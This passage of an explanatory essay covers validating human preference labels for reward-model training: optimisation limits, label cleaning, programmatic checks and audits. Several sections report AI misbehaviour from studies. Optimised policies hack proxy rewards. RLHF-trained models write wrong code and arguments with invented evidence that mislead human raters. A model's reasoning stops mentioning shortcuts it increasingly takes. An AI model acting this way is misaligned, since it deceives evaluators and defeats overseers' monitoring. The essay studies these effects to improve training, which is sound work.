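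A more recent study asks how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of labelled pairs, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit grows very slowly with the number of labels. If pM rises from 10,000 to 100,000, the part of the limit that depends on labels rises 11%, from 4.45σ to 4.94σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels, because a smaller K wastes some of the labels and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

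They tested the relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The proof assumes that the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and that labels depend only on true quality and random noise. The second assumption excludes cases like the disguised failures. In the invented example, quality begins to fall at a KL divergence of only about 3.2, and buying more labels of the same kind would not change that.

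### What a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a score a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with true quality on the behaviour of some base policy. A validation study measures this same correlation. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the score has lower true quality than the base policy. In one of their simulations, the score for a group of self-driving cars is the average speed of traffic, which correlates with shorter journey times when people drive normally. The optimised cars block the motorway's entrance ramps, which keeps traffic on the motorway fast but leaves everyone else stationary.

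They prove a lower limit on the change in true quality. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, averaging this ratio over the responses the new policy writes, and subtracting 1. The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. It requires only that the new policy writes only responses that the base policy could have written, and that r is the correlation with true quality across all the base policy's responses.

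In the invented example, where r is 0.86, the theorem guarantees a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations when the developer chooses the best of ten responses, and the actual gain is 1.3. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at a little over 40 responses, somewhat before quality peaks, and this lower limit is far below zero at 1,000. So a correlation supports a conclusion about the optimised policy as long as that policy stays close to the one on which the developer measured the correlation.

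Laidlaw and colleagues use the theorem to design a training method that subtracts from the score a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. The penalty should be proportional to √(1 − r²), so it is stronger when the correlation is weaker. They argue that this works better than the usual KL penalty because it more heavily penalizes responses that the base policy would almost never have produced.

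The invented example supports them. Choosing the best of ten responses gives a KL divergence of about 1.4 and a chi-squared divergence of about 4.3. Another policy with the same KL divergence could write disguised failures up to 29% of the time. Limiting the chi-squared divergence to 4.3 instead would cap that rate at about 7%.

Their experiment on language models is less decisive. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model as the measure of true quality. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty gave a score of 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the strength of each penalty by its effect on true quality, which a developer normally cannot observe. They also report that the large reward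 model could itself be hacked with enough optimisation.

The r in the formula is a correlation with true quality, but a developer applying the theorem to preference data can only measure a correlation with a check, on tasks that have one. A sample that happens to contain no disguised failures would also give an r of 0.89 instead of 0.86, making the penalty too weak.

### When training misleads the raters

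The experiments above used a model in place of human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges on two tasks where the researchers could also establish which outputs were correct. Their study is therefore the closest test of whether agreement between human judgments and an objective check holds after training.

One task was to write programs, which counted as correct if they passed all the unit tests for the problem, an average of 34. In a pilot study, people judging such programs usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues imitated human judgment by rewarding the policy for passing the two simplest unit tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts nearly as well as different people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 versus 0.63). The verdicts correlated 0.49 with the results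 of the full set of tests.

Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs written by the original model and the trained model. They had ten minutes for each program and did not know which model had written it. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the trained model's programs, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. On problems that both models got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the original model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's.

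The other task was to answer a two-option question about a long passage and argue for the choice. Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a reward model built from public Chatbot Arena votes, and another on a reward model built from careful judgments of the same kind of task.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
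| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% |

With the task-specific reward, people's overall error rate on a question with two options rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The people whose judgments had trained that reward model had no time limit, which evidently did not prevent the problem.

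The trained model's mistakes were harder to catch. The original model's wrong programs typically failed a student's first test, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test the student wrote. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their tests. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

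When Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for actual correctness, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from rewarding what people could verify instead of what was true, not from optimisation alone. Collecting new approval ratings after training would not have revealed the damage either, because approval had gone up.

The policies had about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had time limits of three or ten minutes. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to find. Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators with more expertise, who might have been harder to mislead.

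In October 2026, Google reported a related failure, in which a model's written reasoning lost its validity as a measure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

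A reader of the reasoning could therefore have noticed 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% refers to vocabulary, and reading it as a fall in shortcuts would be a mistake, because shortcuts appear to have increased. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

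Donald Campbell, who devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, later described this pattern in public policy. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the process it was meant to monitor. For example, schools judged by test scores may teach to the test. Gao and colleagues list a 1969 paper by Campbell among the forerunners of the better-known Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The matrix tests an indicator before there is an incentive to distort it, and training a policy on a reward signal creates that incentive. But the law describes only a tendency, so it can't be used to predict how quickly a measure will lose its value.

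### Evidence that early measurements predict results

Some measurements taken before training predict how trained models will turn out. Frick and colleagues designed Preference Proxy Evaluations to find out which ones. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping everything else the same. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model wrote 16 responses. They labelled the response the reward model scored highest "chosen" and one of the others "rejected", then trained the language model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation.

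They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users compared anonymous answers and cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. They correlated the resulting ranking with earlier measurements of the reward models. Some of these measurements used human votes on 16,038 pairs, and others used the programs that marked responses as correct or incorrect.

The best single predictor of the trained models' ranking was simple accuracy, meaning how often the reward model preferred the response that people had preferred. Its correlation with the ranking was 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when using each reward model's weaker categories, such as mathematics or hard prompts, instead of its average. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Accuracy at picking correct responses also predicted the ranking, but less well. Scores on RewardBench,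 the established benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ranking.

This is substantial evidence that at least some measurements made before training matter. A developer choosing among these reward models would have done much better with the accuracy figures than without them. The choice also mattered, since the best trained model would beat the untrained one in about 55% of comparisons, while four of the nine did no better than it.

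With only nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of metrics and categories, so the best combination will look better than it is. The optimisation was mild because the policy learned from a fixed set of its own responses and could not search for new ones that the reward model would overrate. Frick and colleagues caution that other training methods may give different results.

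The outcome they predicted was also a human vote, on the same website that supplied the earlier votes. If voters are biased toward a certain style, a reward model with the same bias will look accurate before training, and its policy will look good afterwards. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ranking for style, its correlations with the human-vote metrics fell slightly, but its correlations with the correctness metrics did not. Wen and colleagues' policies would have done well in this test, since people approved of them more often. The 0.77 shows that early agreement with voters predicts later popularity with voters, but not whether it predicts correctness.

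Later studies give a mixed picture:

- Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling but are a less complete guide to reinforcement learning. There, a high-scoring reward model could give poor results if it came from a different family of models than the policy.
- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on the study's own benchmark explained more than 60%.
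- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark predicts results after training better than others do, for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

In each case, the researchers who built a benchmark found that it predicted better than its rivals. They may have built better benchmarks, but they also chose the tasks used to judge the trained policies, and a benchmark will predict best on tasks that resemble its own. These findings therefore suggest only that a measurement made before training is informative if it covers the kinds of prompts the policy will receive and the kinds of responses it will generate. Malik and colleagues also found that such a measurement is more informative for best-of-n sampling, which can only choose among responses that the original policy already generates.

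These studies held the policy's training fixed and varied the reward model, so they tested the last step, from reward model to policy. None of them compared sets of human labels. A similar experiment that did could show whether the label set with the better matrix also produces the better policy.

### How much optimisation the original evidence can support

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as it was before. If a type of failure occurs in a share q of the original responses, it will occur in at most a share n × q of the chosen ones, however highly the reward model scores those failures.

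A developer can combine this limit with the size of the validation sample. Suppose experts examine 1,000 randomly selected responses and find no serious failure with a high score. At 95% confidence, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 0.3%. Failures would then make up at most about 3% of the output if the developer chooses the best of ten responses, but could make up as much as 95% if the developer chooses the best of 1,000. To keep the 3% limit for the best of 1,000, the experts would have to find no such failures among 100,000 responses.

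Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A KL penalty restrains the average change, but a few kinds of response can still become thousands of times more likely. The developer can measure this because the trained policy and the reference model both assign a probability to any response. If most of the trained policy's responses are only a few times more likely than under the reference model, the original pairs still resemble what the policy writes. If the policy often writes responses that the reference model would almost never have written, the original sample contains hardly any evidence about them, and the developer needs to collect new labels and run new checks on them.

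The prompts also have to stay similar, because a policy that has barely changed on arithmetic questions may still be given long research tasks that no rater judged. Staying close to the original responses only keeps agreement near the level the validation found. If raters approved 30% of wrong programs before training, a cautious developer can expect a rate near 30% afterwards, which may already be too high.

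## What to do with labels that pass or fail

A developer who has filled in the matrix must decide whether to train on the labels, repair them or collect different ones. The choice depends on which criterion, if any, the labels failed.

| Result | First step | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raters change their own answers | Rewrite the question, allow "no difference", or collect several judgments per pair | Leave that kind of prompt out of the label set |
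| Labels and check disagree | Inspect a blind sample for faults in both | Use the measure that survives inspection, or redefine the quality |
| Ratings of one quality follow another | Edit pairs so that one quality changes at a time, or collect separate ratings | Let a program score the quality |
| The labels meet every criterion | Train on the tasks, and up to the amount of optimisation, that the evidence covers | Collect new evidence before going further |

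Repeated judgments help only with errors that raters make independently. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Single ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five raters matched it 80.6%. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Many raters were evidently wrong about the same sentences, and adding a sixth rater would have corrected few of those labels.

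How to handle unstable labels also depends on why they are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers that reflect no preference, and improving the question when people form a view on the spot. They warn that developers who filter out high-disagreement items as low quality also lose legitimately complex cases.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) has a questionnaire that developers can use when labels show poor discrimination. Annotators compared two answers without knowing which one carried a display resembling citations. They said whether the final answers were equivalent, which had more complete support, which had more specific reasoning, and whether the citations added anything of substance. They also chose the answer they preferred or called a tie. A developer can then check whether annotators who preferred the answer with citations also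 thought the citations added something.

### Filtering and relabelling

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They cleaned four public datasets, some labelled by people and some by language models, and trained the same small policy, Llama3-8B, on each version. In the most successful method, six public reward models scored the responses in every pair, and Yeh and Li removed the pair if most of the models scored the rejected response higher. They also tried flipping the label instead of removing the pair. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to the trained policy's responses.

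| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs by majority vote was the only method that raised this score on all four datasets. On HelpSteer2, eight of the 13 methods lowered it. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, they found many greetings and vague requests where both responses were generic or invented. Flipping the label can't fix such a pair, and some of the disputed labels were already correct.

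A reward model scored these trained policies, and it may score responses much as the six reward models used for the cleaning do. Yeh and Li chose the six from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models there shared a base model or had very similar training data. The outcome measures also conflict in places. With a different training algorithm on HelpSteer2, removal lowered the average score from 6.92 to 4.31, although GPT-4o rated responses from the policy trained on the cleaned data as good or better 70.5% of the time.

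Liu and colleagues had more success with flipping labels. They started with 40 million public pairs. People carefully verified some of them, language models labelled more using similar human-verified examples, and two reward models trained on the results sorted the rest. This left 26 million pairs for training. Adding pairs from the other 14 million with their labels reversed raised a reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

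The quality of the filter may explain why flipping labels helped here but mostly hurt in Yeh and Li's study. When Liu and colleagues had people check samples, the people agreed with 92% of the flipped labels, but with only 60% of the flips that two older reward models would have made. Human-verified examples also improved the procedure as a whole. After eight rounds on an early version of the data, the benchmark average reached 83.0 with them and 74.5 without them.

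Liu and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies. Across four benchmarks, a Llama-3.1-8B policy averaged 40.9 with a new reward model, against 34.4 with the best of their previous ones. But the two reward models differ in base model and size as well as in data. The experiments on filtering and flipping used only reward-model benchmarks, so they do not show that either step improves a policy.

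Some methods keep disputed labels but change how they affect training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's pattern of errors and gives more weight to comparisons whose labels look consistent. It assumes that every comparison has one true answer, which is more reasonable for arithmetic than for tone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the split in annotators' votes, so a three-to-one vote can count as 0.75 instead of 1.

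### Why not drop every label that disagrees with the check

Deleting every label that contradicts a good objective check can remove valid labels along with the mistakes. Suppose unit tests pass exactly one of the two patches in each of 1,000 pairs, and raters prefer the passing patch in 820. Of the 180 disagreements, 100 are raters' mistakes and 30 come from faulty tests. In the other 50, the rater had a sound reason to reject working code, such as that the patch rewrote half the file to fix one line.

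Deleting all 180 raises agreement from 82% to 100% without making any rater more accurate. It also discards 80 good labels along with 100 bad ones. The 50 considered rejections are probably the most valuable labels in the set, because they show how much untidiness it takes to outweigh a passed test. After the deletion, every remaining label on these pairs favours the passing patch. A larger weight on correctness then always fits better, so the earlier model of the overall vote has no finite estimate for that weight. The remaining labels only repeat the test results, which the developer already had.

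If reviewers instead inspect the disagreements blind and delete only the 100 mistakes, agreement rises to 820 out of 900, or 91%, and the other 80 labels stay in the dataset. The developer should also set aside a random sample before any filtering and report agreement on that sample, because agreement on the filtered set partly reflects the filtering.

A filter can also raise agreement by keeping only easy pairs. *PADMÉ* (2026), which builds synthetic preference data for testing AI evaluators, checks for this. On 150 pairs, filtering raised the agreement between the synthetic labels and the majority of three annotators from 73.3% to 84.6%. The annotators' average confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the remaining pairs were not noticeably easier. The human votes appear to have been used only to test the filter, which makes the gain more credible than one produced by deleting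 pairs whose labels disagreed with those votes.

### Controlling for length and style

A common way to control for length is to give it its own term when fitting the reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × (length of A − length of B))

The developer estimates r and the length term b together, then leaves out b when scoring responses. If longer answers contain more of what people want, b includes some of the value of their content, so leaving it out penalises useful detail. Balancing the lengths of training pairs has a similar drawback.

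Matched pairs can separate a preference for length itself from a preference for qualities that often accompany it. People mostly rejected the longer version in the edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, so an estimate of b, the effect of length, from those pairs would be negative. A developer who saw long answers winning in ordinary data and assumed that people liked padding would have corrected for a bias these people did not have. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests style-specific labels as another remedy, with raters judging style separately.

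Better data may reduce the problem without a length term. On RM-Bench, the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 80.0% accuracy on pairs with neutral style to 54.0% on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues' model, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 95.0% to 86.5%. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained with their model writes less padding.

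Developers who use AI judges to relabel data may have less reason to worry about length bias than about position bias. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011) in any of the judges whose position bias they measured. They used only one set of instructions, so other instructions could still produce a length bias.

### Letting programs score what they can

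When raters judge a checkable quality badly, the developer can take that quality away from them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system that adds the results of checks to a preference score:

reward = λ × preference score + sum of (weight × check result)

A language model called the router reads the prompt and selects the checks that apply. To check factual accuracy, the system finds claims on which the two responses differ, gathers evidence on them, and scores each response. To check formal instructions such as a word limit, it writes and runs a short program that tests each constraint. Both checks rely on language models, so neither is fully objective.

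Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1, but equal weights don't necessarily give the preference score and the checks equal influence. A check result runs from 0 to 1, while preference scores can have any spread. One failed constraint outweighs the preference difference between two responses if that difference is typically 0.1, but has little effect if it is typically 5.

The preference model alone averaged 56.5% on three benchmarks, and the combined system, running on GPT-4o mini, averaged 72.5%. Replacing both checks with a plain score from GPT-4o mini lost most of the gain, so the improvement didn't come only from adding another model. Routing errors substantially lowered the score of a version that ran mostly on Llama3-8B. It scored 52.9% on one benchmark, but 73.1% when Peng and colleagues always selected the right check.

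This remedy is one of the better supported because it was also used to train a policy. The policy generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the responses with the highest and lowest reward for each prompt were used for direct preference optimisation.

| Test of the policy | Before training | Preference model alone | With checks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
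| IFEval (formal constraints) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Training on preferences alone made the policy worse at factual questions, and adding the checks prevented this. The gains were largest on the qualities the checks measure and very small on open conversation. When the training responses came from other models, the combined reward did slightly worse than the preference model on CELLO and MT-Bench.

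Developers still need human labels for the qualities that no program can score. They can get more from those labels by showing raters mainly pairs that tie on the objective check, such as two patches that both pass, so that raters spend their time on those qualities.

### Giving raters tools, evidence and time

If raters miss errors because they can't verify an answer, giving them better guidance and tools may help more than adding raters. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators curate three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each. The starting model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the average rose by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 before curation. When annotators also had notes on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1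 points. With a full protocol that included search engines and running code, it was 3.2. They did not train a policy for each condition.

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right on 87.7% of sentences, more often than the raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using human ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

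Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output on these hard sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Showing the verdict with the AI's reasoning or confidence led raters to repeat its mistakes. In a validation study, showing raters the verdict would also mean the two methods were no longer independent.

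The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with evidence-assisted raters, but some of the gain may have come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later, from a pool that included earlier participants. In a final round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. Evidence no longer improved these raters' ratings, and the full output with verdicts made their ratings worse. A developer should therefore retest an aid as raters gain experience. The study did not train a policy, and its reference labels came from other, more careful human raters.

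Help from AI can also fail when the task is too hard for the helper. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Critiques from a model of about GPT-4's size did not significantly help them pick the passing solution. Current models would probably write better critiques, but they also write code with subtler faults. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their assumption that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. A critic with a consistent bias could make the policy worse.

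Tools also help AI annotators more on some tasks than others. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested annotators with web search and code execution, and found the clearest gains on advanced coding and mixed results on advanced mathematics.

### Writing out the argument

These remedies repair different steps between a rater's choice and a trained policy, and a developer can easily strengthen one and forget another. A developer can guard against this with the method Kane (2013) proposed in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The investigator writes down every inference from a test response to the use of the score, with the assumptions behind each, then judges whether this argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible.

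*Validation of educational assessments* explains Kane's four inferences. Scoring leads from a performance to a score that records it accurately, and generalisation leads from that score to how the person would do on the test as a whole. Extrapolation leads from test performance to real-life performance, and implication leads from there to a decision.

*Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup and docking*, a study of surgical teams' skill at setting up an operating robot, shows how the method limits a conclusion. A checklist with clear definitions supported the scoring, and agreement between independent raters supported generalisation. Evidence about real practice was partial, and evidence about decisions was the weakest. The study therefore supports using the test to give trainees feedback but not to accredit them. More agreement between raters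 would not have changed that, because it would have strengthened the evidence for generalisation rather than for decisions.

*The interpretation-use argument* reports the complaint that the method is too flexible to be practical. A developer also chooses which inferences to write down, and may leave out an inconvenient one. For preference labels, the omitted inference would probably be the one about the effect of training, which has no counterpart in an ordinary exam.

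### A coding assistant

Suppose a developer wants to use 10,000 pairs of patches, labelled by programmers, to train a coding assistant. The argument for this use needs one inference beyond Kane's four, because the labels train a reward model, which is then used to train the assistant. The findings below are invented.

| Inference | Claim | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A label records which patch the programmer thought better | With random order, the second patch wins 51% of the time |
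| Generalisation | The programmer would choose the same patch again | 82% of 500 repeated labels match, a correlation of 0.64 |
| Extrapolation | The preferred patch works, and a maintainer would accept it | Programmers choose the passing patch in 90% of single-file fixes but 62% of larger changes |
| Learning | The reward model responds to what the programmers responded to | It picks the passing patch in 86% of single-file fixes; adding needless comments changes 12% of its choices |
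| Implication | Training on its scores improves the assistant | No evidence yet |

The extrapolation claim is about two qualities, but the finding covers only one. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation* (2022), an earlier study of 46 programmers, found that ratings of a piece of code's value, its accuracy and the effort it would require all correlated with both test results and the code's similarity to a reference solution. The ratings converged with the objective measures but did not discriminate between qualities, so the developer needs maintainers to review a sample of patches that pass the tests.

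For larger changes, programmers are barely better than chance at identifying the working patch, so tests should determine correctness, and programmers should compare only patches that pass. For single-file fixes, the labels are good enough for a trial. Adding a needless comment changed 12% of choices, so the reward model's training data should include pairs that differ only in such a comment and that raters label as ties.

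The developer can then state what the pass covers. For example, they might allow training only on single-file fixes in projects with hidden tests, and only with selection of the best of at most ten responses, until new evidence justifies more. An engineer who later wants to train on database migrations can see that the pass doesn't cover them.

### Checking again during training

The last inference in the table requires evidence from the policy. At set intervals, the developer should take fresh outputs, run hidden tests on them and have people judge them. The developer should track the share of wrong outputs that people approve, because approval can rise while correctness stays flat, as it did in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. They never showed an evaluator the same question twice, since the evaluator might do better the second time.

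A developer needs about 110 wrong outputs from each of the original and trained policies to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one in the programming task, from about 30% to 48%. Tests can find these with little effort. If a policy fails a fifth of its tasks, about 550 outputs will include 110 wrong ones. Adding an equal number of correct outputs, so that raters can't assume everything is wrong, brings the total to 440 judgments for the two policies. At ten minutes each, these take about 73 hours.

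Realistic software tasks take longer to judge. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), three professionals audited an automated judge's verdicts on 946 attempts by coding agents, at about one task an hour. At that rate, 440 judgments would take three people nearly four weeks. By comparison, Liu and colleagues estimate that a preference label costs $0.10 to $0.70.

Auditing a small random sample takes much less work and is often enough to catch a large drop in agreement. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) compared 100 of its machine-verified labels with human judgments and found 96% agreement, which is compatible with a true rate of about 90% to 99%. In *SWE-Cycle*, a second researcher rechecked 48 cases blind and found one error, so the true error rate could be as high as 11%. Samples of this size would reveal a fall in agreement from 90% to 60% but probably not one from 90% to 85%. A sample of 100 also has a 37% chance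 of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of outputs.

A sensible compromise is to run the hidden tests at every interval and audit about 100 outputs each time, half chosen at random and half from those with the highest reward. The larger comparison can wait until the reward rises without a matching rise in test results, or until the developer wants to extend training beyond the stated range. The developer can also search for more pairs like the ones the reward model gets wrong, as Liu and colleagues did when choosing what to label next. Those pairs are useful for training but overstate the error rate, so the developer has to estimate that rate from the random half and keep that half out of the training data.
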